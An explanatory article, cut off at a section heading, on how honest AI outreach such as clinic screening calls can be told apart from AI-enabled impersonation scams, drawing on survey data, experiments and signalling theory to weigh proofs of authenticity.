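# How legitimate AI outreach can prove it is trustworthy when scams look identical

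## Why honest AI outreach and fraud look the same to the recipient

Unsolicited AI outreach is a call, text, email or other contact that an AI system starts with a person who did not ask for it. Hospitals use it to remind patients about tests, and banks can use it to ask about a suspicious payment. The organisation the system acts for is the sender, and the person contacted is the recipient. Criminals use the same technology for impersonation scams, in which they pretend to be an organisation or person the recipient trusts. The contact alone is often no longer enough for a recipient to tell honest outreach from a scam, so an honest sender has to offer proof that a scammer cannot.

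A woman of 58 gets a call from a local number. A natural, friendly voice greets her by name, says it is calling from a clinic in her town, and tells her that her bowel cancer screening is overdue. The clinic can post her a home test kit today if she confirms her address and date of birth. She cannot remember when she last had a test. A scammer can copy all five things she has to go on: the number, the voice, the clinic's name, what the caller knows about her, and the request.

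The number is weak evidence because of spoofing, which makes a call or message show a false number, name or address. The clinic's name is even weaker evidence, since anyone can say it. In June and November 2025, the FBI issued public warnings about criminals who pose as health insurers.

The voice tells her little because she has never met the clinic's receptionist, so a scammer does not have to imitate anyone in particular. Even a voice she knew well would not prove who was calling. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports that the security firm McAfee needed only a three-second recording to produce a clone with an 85% match to the speaker. In May a caller told Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter sobbing. Del Mastro followed his instructions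 for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico before she called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

The caller may have got the woman's information from a leak, or may be guessing. Artera (2026), a company that sells AI outreach to health systems, says nearly a third of eligible American adults have not had colorectal screening. A scammer who calls people of the right age at random and tells them they are overdue will be right about one time in three.

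The request also looks the same. The clinic needs her address to send the kit, and an identity thief would want the same address and date of birth. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) defines "phishing/spoofing" as unsolicited emails, texts and calls "purportedly from a legitimate company" that ask for personal, financial or login details. Without the word "purportedly", the definition would fit the honest clinic's call exactly.

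### Who makes these calls

The woman's call closely resembles real ones. In September 2024 an AI agent named Ana phoned patients of WellSpan Health, a health system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, to discuss colorectal screening in English or Spanish and offer a test kit. Bhimani, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities in Colorectal Cancer*, analysed the 1,878 patients on the list. Ana reached 69.6% of the Spanish speakers and 53.0% of the English speakers, and 18.2% and 7.1% respectively agreed to receive a kit. In total, 191 people agreed, about one in ten. The study did not track how many of them completed the test, and some of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, the company that built Ana.

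For a patient trying to tell whether a call is real, WellSpan's choice of whom to call matters more than the rates. WellSpan picked people without an active online account at the health system, because email and similar channels were unlikely to reach them. That was sensible for public health, but it also meant that Ana was phoning the patients least able to log in and check whether the call was real.

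Other health providers have followed. Atlantic Health, which serves patients in and around New Jersey, uses Artera's agents to guide people through preparing for a colonoscopy, and 43% of the patients contacted in the first 30 days picked up, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Atlantic Health Partners with Artera to Improve Colonoscopy Outreach*. More than 1,000 providers use an outbound agent from Assort Health, a start-up, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Assort Health rolls out outbound AI agent for personalized patient outreach*. It books flu shots, chases referrals, reschedules appointments and collects unpaid bills. One orthopaedic practice told the company that 89% of patients with outstanding balances paid all or part of them. These are company figures, but they show that some genuine AI contacts ask for money, which is awkward for anyone who gives advice about scams.

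Outside medicine, the evidence is less complete. Gradient Labs advertises an agent that contacts financial firms' customers by text, email and voice about fraud checks and debts, but the advertising doesn't show how many banks have bought it. Sales firms can use similar software to look for customers. An AI assistant can also phone a restaurant or a garage for someone, and then the business has to decide whether to believe the caller.

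Public bodies have gone furthest with AI outreach in South Korea, where AI systems phone older people who live alone to ask how they are. By August 2024, 128 cities, counties and districts had adopted one such service, with 30,000 users, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone Adopted by Over Half*. ICT&health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026) describes a Korean bot that calls tens of thousands of seniors every day. These calls are not fully unsolicited. In Yangcheon-gu, a district of Seoul, officials must first get each recipient's consent, which takes some persuading, according to The Asia Business Daily. Consent helps prove that a call is genuine because people who have signed up expect it, but the woman with the overdue screening isn't expecting a call.

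There is still little evidence that generative AI calls raise screening rates. Goiana-da-Silva, Tude-Graça and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing conversational generative artificial intelligence and natural language processing*, propose such calls for the public screening programme of the Azores, but acknowledge that none of the studies they cite has measured how a generative voice system affects the number of people who respond to invitations or return kits.

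### How the old clues disappeared

For years people had easy ways to spot a fraud. Scam emails were full of spelling mistakes and odd grammar, and automated calls played a stiff recording that could not answer questions. These clues were never proof, but they worked because fluent writing and live conversation took skilled labour, and somebody sending a million messages could not afford much of it.

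Language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce fluent official prose in most major languages for almost nothing. The FBI describes investment scammers who use AI to generate thousands of conversations, different for each target, so a suspicious recipient who searches online for the wording may find no match. A typical voice agent converts the recipient's speech to text, has a language model write a reply, and reads the reply aloud through a speech synthesiser that reproduces human timing and pitch. Copying a particular person's voice is not much harder. Arshad reports that when Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning products in March 2025, four let its researchers clone a voice from public audio, requiring only a ticked box to confirm that they had the right.

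Honest senders now use the same AI tools as scammers. A clinic's reminder once came from a receptionist or on letterhead, but now a synthetic voice may deliver it. A recipient who hangs up on every synthetic voice will therefore hang up on some clinics.

It is hard to say how much fraud relies on AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893,346,472. That is about 2% of the year's roughly one million complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The AI label means only that a complaint refers to AI, and the FBI's tables for older victims show that it was not in use in 2023 or 2024, so the figures can't show a trend. Investment scams accounted for most of the AI-related losses, at $632 million. The categories closest to the clinic call are much smaller, with 803 AI complaints out of 191,561 for phishing/spoofing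 and 260 out of 32,424 for government impersonation. People who gave their age as 60 or over filed 14% of the AI complaints and bore 39% of the AI-related losses.

The FBI infers from the far larger total for investment fraud that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That may be right, but the gap would also appear if most investment scams used no AI. In a Gallup survey of American adults, which Arshad cites, 12% of the scams respondents reported involved AI or a deepfake. Both the FBI's AI figure and Gallup's depend on victims noticing that AI was used.

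### Whether people can hear the difference

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether people notice when a voice is AI-generated. The researchers wrote four scam scripts: a bank alert, a tax office, a lottery win and a game-show prize. Two American men recorded them in calm and urgent tones, and the researchers generated matching versions with Play.ht, one of the four commercial speech tools that Consumer Reports faulted. This gave 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, half human and half AI. Twenty-two US adults heard all of them in random order and marked each one as AI, human or unsure.

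On average, participants identified 6 of the 16 clips correctly, or 37.5%. The paper overstates this result by calling it worse than chance, because the researchers counted every "unsure" as a mistake. A listener who answered "unsure" to a quarter of the clips and guessed blindly on the rest would also average 37.5%. The more reliable finding is that participants labelled human clips as AI about as often as they labelled AI clips as AI, so their answers gave almost no information about which was which.

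Participants most often answered "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips. They cited pauses, breaths and filler words as signs of a real person, but the researchers had written the same "uh" and "um" into the scripts for both kinds of voice. They took smooth or flat delivery as a sign of a machine, which counted against some of the human recordings. The nine participants who had taken part in cybersecurity training averaged 9.6 mistakes, compared with 10 for the whole group.

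The exact percentages deserve little weight because the study used 22 listeners, one speech tool and male American voices, and listeners could not talk back to the caller. The general result fits earlier work, including a review of 56 studies, cited by Bhatti and colleagues, that found people inconsistent at detecting deepfakes. For a clinic, the mistakes about real people are more troubling, because a recipient may think a human nurse with a clear, even voice is a fake.

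### Who is calling, what is calling, and why

All 16 clips in that experiment were scams, so even a listener who correctly judged whether each voice was synthetic would not have learned which calls to trust. One participant decided that a clip was "definitely AI generated by that particular bank for customer services" and took the synthetic voice as a reason to believe the bank was really calling.

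A person who answers a call wants to know who is calling, whether the caller is a machine, and whether its purpose is honest. Public discussion of AI scams tends to treat these as one question, and each technical remedy addresses only part of the problem.

Authentication checks that a contact comes from the number, domain or organisation it names. It does not show that the purpose is honest, because a fraudster can register a company, lease a phone number and make properly authenticated calls from it. Authentication is hardest when the caller does not represent an organisation, as with an AI agent acting for a private individual. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that such agents need a stable, identifiable address, much as companies have a registration, so that others can hold them to account.

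Disclosure and provenance address whether the caller is a machine. Disclosure means telling the recipient that an AI is speaking or writing, which some laws now require. Provenance is a record or mark that shows where content came from and whether AI made it. An honest sender can supply both, and the woman would still not know whether to give her date of birth. Ana was a machine offering a kit, and the man who called Deborah Del Mastro was, as far as anyone knows, human.

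No comparable label exists for an honest purpose. The recipient has to infer it from who the sender is, what the caller asks for, and whether the caller objects to her hanging up and calling the clinic herself. Much of what an honest sender can do is make that inference easier.

### Telling better, or only trusting less

A recipient can believe a scam, or she can make a false rejection by treating a genuine contact as a scam. She can easily avoid the first mistake by never answering unknown numbers, as roughly 85% of consumers already do in surveys cited by ABA Banking Journal (2026). But then she also misses every genuine call from an unfamiliar number.

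Psychologists who study decisions under uncertainty distinguish sensitivity from caution. Sensitivity is how well a person tells scams from genuine contacts. Caution is how readily they call a contact a scam, whether or not it is one. Someone who rejects every contact is as cautious as possible, and someone who trusts every contact isn't cautious at all, but neither has any sensitivity.

Suppose that over a year the woman receives 50 scam calls and 50 genuine ones, and refuses 30 of the scams and 10 of the genuine calls. After seeing a campaign about AI fraud, she refuses 40 of 50 scams and 20 of 50 genuine calls. She has become warier of honest callers and scammers alike, but by the standard measure of sensitivity she is no better at telling them apart. She would have improved if she had refused 40 scams and still only 10 genuine calls. An agency that counts only the scams she refuses will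 record 40 in both cases.

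## Measuring how much genuine help is refused

We can't tell whether the woman has become a better judge of calls or only warier without counting the genuine calls she refuses. These are harder to count than scams, which leave complaints and bank records. When she ignores a genuine call, she may never learn what it was about, and the clinic's log shows only that nobody answered. Most available figures come from asking people what they remember ignoring.

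### What people say they ignore

The highest figure comes from Truecaller, whose app identifies callers and blocks spam. Its *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (2026) reports that 82% of the Americans surveyed said they had ignored important calls or texts in the past year for fear of a scam, up from 59% in 2024. A person who ignored one such text all year counts toward the 82%. A Truecaller executive made it sound like a habit when he said in ConsumerAffairs' *Why Americans are letting calls go to voicemail* that 82% of Americans "now ignore important calls".

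Hiya, which sells call protection to phone networks, surveyed more than 12,000 people in six countries in December 2025 and January 2026. In Hiya's *Survey* (2026), 34% said their trust in phone calls had fallen and 16% said it had risen. The company's chief executive concluded that people are missing calls "that matter", according to Telecompetitor's *Trust in phone calls declines as AI voice scams spread* (2026). Answers about trust can't show this, because people may trust calls less and still answer the same ones.

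MaxContact, which sells software to call centres, surveyed 1,000 British adults who had dealt with a call centre in the previous 18 months, and 69% said they always or often screen calls from unknown numbers. MaxContact's *What UK customers really want from contact centres in 2026* (2026) reports that 46% had ignored a message from a legitimate company because they assumed it was a scam. CXM's *UK Consumers Are Screening Out Legitimate Businesses* (2026), a trade-press account of the same survey, reports that half (500 people) had done so, and that 46% of call screeners cited fear of fraud. MaxContact's page may have mixed up the two numbers.

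Of the people who had ignored a genuine message, 77% reported a consequence: 21% missed an appointment, 21% missed a payment deadline, and 37% had to contact the company later to sort out a problem. These shares are probably too high for ignored messages in general, because people who suffered no harm may never have learned that the message was genuine.

All three companies sell tools for people or businesses with this problem, and all three rely on self-reports. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, sells no such tools. Its *Experiences of suspicious calls, texts and app messages* (2024) surveyed an online panel of 2,128 adults, weighted to match the UK population, in early 2024. Among mobile users who look at the number before answering, 12% said they never answer one they don't recognise and 30% said they rarely do. More than half said they answer at least sometimes, whereas in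 the surveys ABA Banking Journal cites, roughly 85% of consumers leave unknown numbers unanswered.

Ofcom also asked why people leave mobile calls unanswered. The most common reason, at 68%, was avoiding marketing, spam or suspicious callers, which combines fear with annoyance. Another 30% said that an important caller would leave a message, so for them not answering only postpones the decision about whether to respond. The share of mobile users who had received a suspicious text in the previous three months fell from 74% in 2021 to 56% in 2024. This fieldwork predates much of the AI calling described earlier, but the fall shows that not every measure gets worse each year.

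Even a well-run survey picks up differences in how cautious people are. Commsrisk's *10 Takeaways from Big UK Consumer Survey of Suspicious Calls and Messages* found that 301 of the 378 people who reported a suspicious app message also reported a suspicious text. If the two were unrelated, the overlap would be about 193. Scammers may contact the same people through both channels, or some people may be more cautious and call more things suspicious. Self-reports cannot separate that caution from real exposure.

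Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) has the strongest sampling. It is a probability-based survey of 5,173 American adults, funded largely by banks, phone companies and technology firms. Four in ten said someone tries to scam them every day. Gallup asked about money lost to scams, not how many genuine contacts people refused, but its interviews with 20 victims and members of their households show how people can start to refuse genuine contacts. One man said that since his mother fell for a scam text, she asks the family about every text she gets from a bank, sometimes waiting until he is back from school. A woman who had lost money through a fraudulent social media advert found the jewellery she wanted for her daughter on another site but was afraid to buy it.

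### Judging genuine and fake texts

In an experiment, the researcher knows which messages are genuine and doesn't have to rely on recipients' memories. The most readily cited figure for false rejection comes from a 2023 study by Cori Faklaris, Heather Lipford and Sarah Tabassum. They showed American survey-takers simulated texts, some modelled on scams and others on genuine messages. *Mitigating Smishing* (Faklaris, 2024) reports that about 18% fell for the scam texts, but 76.5% judged the genuine ones to be fake.

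Taken together, the two results suggest that participants could hardly tell the texts apart. They rejected roughly 82% of the scams and 76.5% of the genuine messages, and a person who called four texts in five fake without reading them would have done almost as well. The usual index of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", converts each rejection rate into a standard score, z, and subtracts one from the other:

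d′ = z(0.82) − z(0.765) ≈ 0.92 − 0.72 ≈ 0.2

A score of zero means a person cannot tell scams from genuine contacts. The woman with the overdue screening scores about 1.1 both before and after the campaign that made her warier. The 0.2 is a rough estimate, because Faklaris gives shares of participants, and "falling for" a scam may be a different test from judging a message fake.

Faklaris suggests three possible reasons why fewer people fell for scam texts than in an older phishing study, in which 52% said they would click. Security training may have improved, people may spot scams more easily because they see so many, or most phone users may now judge any text to be a scam by default. The last explanation fits the 76.5% best.

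The experiment probably exaggerates how often people reject genuine texts in ordinary life, because participants who read a simulated delivery notice have no parcel on the way. In Ofcom's survey, 73% said they consider whether they were expecting a message when deciding if it is genuine, the most common answer. It is sensible to suspect a notice about a parcel you never ordered, even if a real courier sent it. But unsolicited outreach is always unexpected, so the experiment may be more realistic for the clinic offering a screening kit than for the courier.

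Newer research has not replaced that 2023 figure with a better one. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers, including 25 on how people perceive and fall for scam texts, and found little long-term or real-world testing.

One newer source, *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025), does record behaviour. It analysed texts that phone users had forwarded as suspicious to 7726, the number for reporting them. About 40% were scams, 35% were ordinary spam, and 23% could not be classified because of links they contained. Another 7,143 texts, or 1.35%, delivered one-time passcodes, the short codes that a bank or website sends to confirm a login.

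A passcode that nobody asked for can mean that someone else is trying to log in, so a reported passcode is not necessarily a genuine message mistaken for a scam. Which?'s *Scam calls* describes a man named Rhys who received a genuine text from Lloyds Bank during a scam call. The scammer had triggered it by trying to enter his account, and the text made the call more believable. Rhys lost £225, which his bank refunded. Reporting that text would have been the right response, even though the bank had sent it. The 7726 figures also cover only texts that people forwarded, so they cannot give the share of all genuine texts that recipients reject.

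### Refusals in clinics and hospitals

Health services know how many people they fail to reach, but they seldom know why. In *Improving Engagement With Breast Cancer Screening Through Structured Telephone Outreach*, staff phoned 361 uninsured patients who were overdue for screening and offered a referral for a free mammogram. They never reached 251 (69.5%), despite several attempts. Of the 110 they did reach, 70 accepted and 40 declined.

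Most people who heard the offer found it attractive, and for every patient who said no, about six dropped out before having a conversation. Some of these 251 patients must have seen an unknown number and feared a scam. Others had probably changed their number or were at work, and we can't tell from the study how many were in each group.

Automated calls show similar gaps. *Implementation of an "opt-out" tobacco treatment program in six hospitals* reports that an automated system in South Carolina reached 1,860 of 4,308 eligible patients after discharge, about 43%. It reached just over a fifth at one site and more than half at another. Since the sites used the same kind of call, much of the variation must come from the patients or their contact details.

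Even when a call reaches someone, a refusal doesn't show whether they distrusted the caller. WellSpan's AI agent Ana spoke with English-speaking patients for about four minutes on average, according to *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, yet few of them agreed to a test kit. An average can hide many instant hang-ups, but four minutes is a long time to stay on a call that seems fraudulent. Some of those patients probably believed Ana and didn't want the kit.

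The closest evidence that distrust leads people to refuse help comes from the staff interviews in *Artificial intelligence machine learning-driven outpatient appointment management*. Hospital staff used software that predicted which patients would miss appointments and then contacted them. The system sometimes marked a text as failed, and staff presumed the patient had blocked the number. The researchers suggest that fear of spam may explain the blocking.

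The interviews also showed that callers could tell patients the date and time of an appointment but, when asked, could not say which site it was at because the dashboard did not show it. To a patient, a legitimate caller who knows some personal details but cannot answer an obvious question sounds like a scammer.

People have always had reasons to avoid their creditors that have nothing to do with scams, so it is risky to treat all avoidance as fear of fraud. In the MaxContact survey, 37% said they would be least likely to answer calls from loan, credit and debt companies, more than for any other sector. CXM points out that people in financial difficulty may therefore miss genuine help, such as offers of repayment plans or Breathing Space, a British scheme that pauses most debt collection.

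### What a missed call costs

The best evidence of how much such contact helps comes from a randomised trial at Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia. Staff first surveyed 186 patients who had missed appointments, and the most common explanation, given by 22%, was that they hadn't known they had one. Penn Medicine then used a statistical model to identify patients likely to miss a visit. All of them received the usual text reminders, and a randomly chosen group also received an automated call that let them confirm, cancel or reschedule. The calls used an ordinary phone menu without generative AI.

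Penn Medicine's *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (2026) reports a four-week trial in 2024 with 59,994 patients. Adding the call cut missed appointments from 11.3% to 9.6% and raised completed ones from 75.9% to 77.8%, or one extra completed visit for about every 53 patients in the call group. The effect on missed appointments was strongest among the patients at highest risk. Completed visits rose most among Black patients, which narrowed an existing gap. The improvement lasted through six months of follow-up with more than 244,000 patients.

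The trial measured the benefit of calling but did not record how many patients took the call for a scam. Its result can still help estimate how many completed visits are lost when patients refuse calls. Suppose that half of the patients answered and that the call did nothing for the rest. The 1.9-point average gain would then mean a 3.8-point gain among those who answered. If distrust kept another 10% of all patients from answering, and they would have benefited equally, about four completed visits would be lost per 1,000 patients called. The true number depends on the answer rate, and voicemail would complicate the estimate. The patients in the trial also had a booked appointment with a hospital they knew, so a caller offering something new would probably meet more suspicion.

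### Distrust or lack of time

Software maintainers, who look after programs that other people rely on, keep better records of refused help than clinics do. Strangers send them reports of security flaws, increasingly written with AI, and the maintainers check each report and record whether it was valid. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, have refused help for two different reasons.

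In July 2025, curl's lead developer wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) that about 20% of that year's security reports were AI-generated junk and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. The project asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, three or four did and then people stopped admitting it. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

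Then the reports improved. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) writes that by April, 15–16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, at or above the rate before AI, although almost every report now involved AI. Many of the rest described real bugs that were not security flaws. Reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, and in *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg saying in May that the team was receiving more than one a day.

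Curl then accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, as FeedBagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026* (2026) records. The maintainers knew that about one report in six was valid, and the pause had much more to do with the time needed to assess reports than with distrust. A careful report can take hours or days to assess, and Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, notes that better reports take longer. The strain is not limited to curl. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, describes a Linux Foundation survey in which the maintainers of large projects named burnout as their top concern.

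Proof of identity would not have gotten a report into curl's inbox in July. Stenberg (2026), in *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, says that maintainers rarely care whether AI found a problem, but care a great deal whether it is real and how serious it is. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that the shortage is now in deciding which reports are real, and that outsiders can help with this only if the maintainers already trust them.

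It helps when senders filter and check AI findings before reporting them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked private reports for six projects.

Ordinary phone users are in a milder version of the same position. Hiya's respondents receive an average of seven unwanted calls a week. In the MaxContact survey, 46% of people who screen calls said they do it for fear of fraud, and 45% because they are tired of spam and sales calls. Authentication might win over people who fear fraud, but to reach people who are tired of calls, a sender has to call less often and only when it has something worth the interruption.

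### Why the response rate misleads

Most senders judge outreach by how many people respond. Suppose a clinic texts people who are overdue for screening, and 24% ask for a kit. It then tries two new versions, one sent through a channel that confirms the clinic's name on the recipient's phone, and the other with warmer wording and a deadline. Each raises the response to 28%, so the clinic would rate them as equally good in its report.

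The versions are not equally good, because a scammer can copy the deadline overnight. To see which is better, the clinic has to know how people would respond to a fraudulent copy of each. The figures below are invented, except for the 15% for the ordinary imitation, which is about the share of people who responded to a scam text in the experiment *Users really do respond to smishing* (2022).

| Version of the text | Response to the clinic's own text | Response to an imitation |
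|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24% | 15% |
| Authenticated | 28% | 15% |
| Warmer wording and a deadline | 28% | 20% |

The authenticated text and the persuasive text each help four more people in every 100. The authenticated text gives scammers no advantage, but a scammer who copies the persuasive one deceives five more in every 100. If scams outnumber genuine texts in the recipient's inbox, the persuasive text does more harm than good, even though the clinic's own results look excellent.

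The response rate also doesn't show why people refused. A clinic needs to know how many people noticed the text, how many of those believed it, and how many who believed it wanted the kit. Only people who noticed the text and took it for a scam made a false rejection. The clinic can estimate their number by asking a random sample of non-responders, by letter or at their next visit, whether they saw the text and what they thought of it. It should not ask by the same kind of text, because the most suspicious people will ignore that one too.

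### A trial with a harmless imitation

A proper test randomly assigns recipients to four groups. One group gets the clinic's ordinary text and another gets the authenticated version. The other two get harmless imitations of those texts, sent by the researchers with the clinic's permission. Each imitation copies everything a scammer could copy, including the name, the wording and any claim that the message is verified, and omits only the proof. Because assignment is random, differences in response between the groups should come from the texts.

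The imitation must not take anything from the people it fools. It can count link taps and key presses, but it should never collect dates of birth or addresses. Anyone who taps the link should immediately see a page that explains the test, confirms that nobody has recorded their personal details, and shows them how to reach the clinic using a number already on their letters. Everyone else in the trial should get the same explanation when it ends, with a chance to withdraw their data.

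Asking for consent can skew the results, because somebody who has just agreed to receive a fake text will look out for one. Researchers usually compromise by asking weeks ahead, telling people that they will receive real and test messages over several months without saying when. Even so, the people who agree are likely to be more trusting than those who don't, who are the people the clinic most wants to learn about. The debriefing may also leave some patients warier of the clinic, so the researchers should check later whether they still answer its calls.

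Age matters as well. Of the 265 people in the survey sample for *Users really do respond to smishing*, 12 were 45 or older, and the woman with the overdue screening is 58. Measuring responses to both genuine and fake messages would also suit scam warnings, which researchers have tested in Kenya, in Nigeria and at UCLA.

The number of people the trial needs depends on the size of the improvement. With a 5% risk of mistaking chance for an effect and an 80% probability, or power, of detecting a real one, the standard formula for each group is:

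n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the response rate to the ordinary text and p₂ the response rate to the authenticated one. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. For a rise from 24% to 28%, the bracket comes to 0.384 and the squared difference to 0.0016, so each group needs about 1,900 people. WellSpan's whole call list would roughly fill one group. Detecting a smaller effect, such as Penn Medicine's 1.9-point gain in completed visits, would take far more people, about 7,700 patients per group.

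The researchers have to count all 1,900 people in the result, including those who never open the text. A confirmed name on the screen changes who reads the message, so comparing only the people who read it would lose the benefit of randomising.

Showing that authentication does not help scammers takes more people than showing that it helps patients. If the baseline response to the imitation is 15%, each imitation group needs about 5,000 people to rule out a rise of more than two percentage points, with 80% power and a 2.5% risk of wrongly declaring the text safe. A trial with two groups of 1,900 and two of 5,000 would need nearly 14,000 people, too many for most single clinics but well within reach of a health system the size of Penn Medicine.

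## Choosing proofs that a scammer cannot copy

Before running such a trial, the clinic has to pick a proof worth testing. A sign of trustworthiness helps a recipient identify honest senders only if they can produce it more easily than dishonest ones can. Economists worked out this basic rule in the early 1970s while studying used cars and job applicants.

### Used cars and job applicants

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, imagined a market in which sellers know how good their cars are and buyers don't. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at any price p up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of p/2. A buyer values that car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price, so no cars sell.

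The woman with the overdue screening is in the buyer's position. She can't tell which unknown callers are honest, so she treats them all as the average caller deserves. If honest callers then give up, the average gets worse. Akerlof counted the honest business that fraud drives away as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with the money that victims lose.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how a good applicant can avoid being treated as average. Suppose some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer can't tell which are which. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y but the more productive ones only y/2, perhaps because they find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a set level, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

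Getting y* of education raises anyone's pay by 1. It costs the less productive workers y*, so they won't get it if y* is more than 1. It costs the more productive workers y*/2, so they will get it if y* is less than 2. When y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, and the employer's guess about them is right. If the education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and it wouldn't show the employer who is more productive.

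For a clinic and a scammer, the rule has two halves:

cost to the clinic < what the clinic gains if the recipient believes it

cost to the scammer > what the scammer gains if the recipient believes him

In Spence's model, all workers gain the same amount, so only their costs matter, but a clinic and a scammer gain very different amounts. The man who convinced Deborah Del Mastro made $5,400 from one call, while a clinic gets a returned test kit. If both can buy a proof at the same price, the scammer may be more willing to pay for it. The best proofs therefore use something that the clinic already has and a scammer would have to steal, such as control of its phone number or a code that it gave the patient in person.

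It also matters whether a scammer has to pay for a proof once or for every call. A scammer who spends $200 on a company registration and then phones 10,000 people has paid two cents per person.

### Signs that have become too cheap

A scammer can copy polite wording, a logo, personal details and a warm voice. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) points out that generative AI lets an attacker keep trying until a fake looks right. Scammers like newer messaging services partly because those services display crisp corporate logos, according to Which?'s *How fake delivery texts fuel a fraud empire*. Warmth is also easy to copy. After a week of chatting, the 22 participants in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) trusted an AI partner more than a human one.

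*Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (2026), a paper on fraudulent job adverts, describes signals that look expensive to send but are free. They keep working as long as people remember when they were expensive.

Tailored cover letters became a weaker signal on the freelance website Freelancer.com after AI could write them. In April 2023, the site gave some paying members a button that wrote a cover letter to fit the job. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) covers more than five million letters from before and after the change. Before it, a letter that closely matched the job post made a callback more likely. Afterwards, the correlation between a close match and a callback fell by 52%.

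It also fell for letters that workers had written without the button, because employers couldn't see who had used it. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier and may have caused some of the drop. Either way, a clinic receptionist now gets less credit for taking trouble over a polite, well-worded call. The employers turned to workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake because the site calculates them from past jobs. The correlation between those scores and callbacks rose by 22%.

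### What a cue does to the odds

Suppose 100 callers claim to be from the woman's clinic and 10 of them are genuine. She might hear a friendly voice that knows her name in 90% of the genuine calls and 80% of the fake ones, which makes 9 genuine calls and 72 fakes. Hearing such a voice therefore raises the chance that a call is genuine only from 10% to 11% (9 in 81).

Now suppose that 90% of genuine calls and only 1% of fake ones carry some proof. That makes 9 genuine calls and, on average, 0.9 of a fake one, so a call with the proof has a 91% chance of being genuine. The general rule is easiest to state in odds, which here start at 10 to 90, or 1 to 9:

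odds after = odds before × (share of genuine calls with the cue ÷ share of fake calls with the cue)

The friendly voice multiplies the odds that a call is genuine by 1.125, and the proof multiplies them by 90. A cue's rarity among fake calls matters much more than how common it is among genuine ones.

A new proof starts with few users. The table shows what changes if only 30% of genuine callers have adopted it.

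| What the woman notices | Genuine calls like this | Fake calls like this | Chance that the call is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly voice that knows her name | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| The proof, when 90% of genuine callers use it | 9 | 0.9 | 91% |
| The proof, when 30% use it | 3 | 0.9 | 77% |
| No proof, when 90% use it | 1 | 89.1 | 1% |
| No proof, when 30% use it | 7 | 89.1 | 7% |

Even at 30% adoption, the proof is worth having, and a clinic that adopts it early benefits without waiting for other clinics. But a missing proof means little, because it lowers the chance that a call is genuine only from 10% to 7%. If a public campaign told people to hang up on any call without the proof, they would hang up on seven in ten genuine callers.

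Since 1 July 2026, phones in Australia have labelled texts "Unverified" if the organisation sending them has not registered its sender name. ACMA, the Australian communications regulator, tells people that such a text may be a scam or may come from a real business that hasn't registered yet. That is accurate, but it does little to help the recipient tell which it is.

In the example, keeping the scammers' rate at 1% matters more than raising adoption above 30%. If scammers put the proof on 5% of their calls, then at 30% adoption a call that carries it has only a 40% chance of being genuine. Raising adoption to 90% would increase that to 67%, still below the original 77%. The scammers' rate won't stay at 1% by itself, since they have more reason to forge a proof once people trust it.

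### A proof that people didn't weigh

The arithmetic assumes that the recipient notices the proof and knows what it means. Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*, tested this with 780 people in Zaria, in northern Nigeria, most of them small business owners. Staff at the researchers' lab gave everyone a five-digit code and explained that it would show whether later messages were authentic. Three weeks later the researchers texted everyone to ask for their month and year of birth. A random selection of the texts included the recipient's code.

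Of the people whose text had no code, 24.6% replied. The reply rate was 3.4 percentage points higher with the code, a difference that could easily be chance. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of nearly 10, so a useful effect is still possible. When Byrne and colleagues phoned a week later, people who hadn't replied most often said they had been busy or had forgotten. The researchers don't treat the result as conclusive about such codes.

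The replies to the texts without a code are more worrying. A quarter of the people who got these texts sent part of their date of birth, even though they had heard that genuine messages would include a code. Some probably remembered the lab and guessed correctly who was asking. Still, a clinic that hands out codes can't assume that patients will notice when a scammer leaves the code out.

### Comparing the proofs

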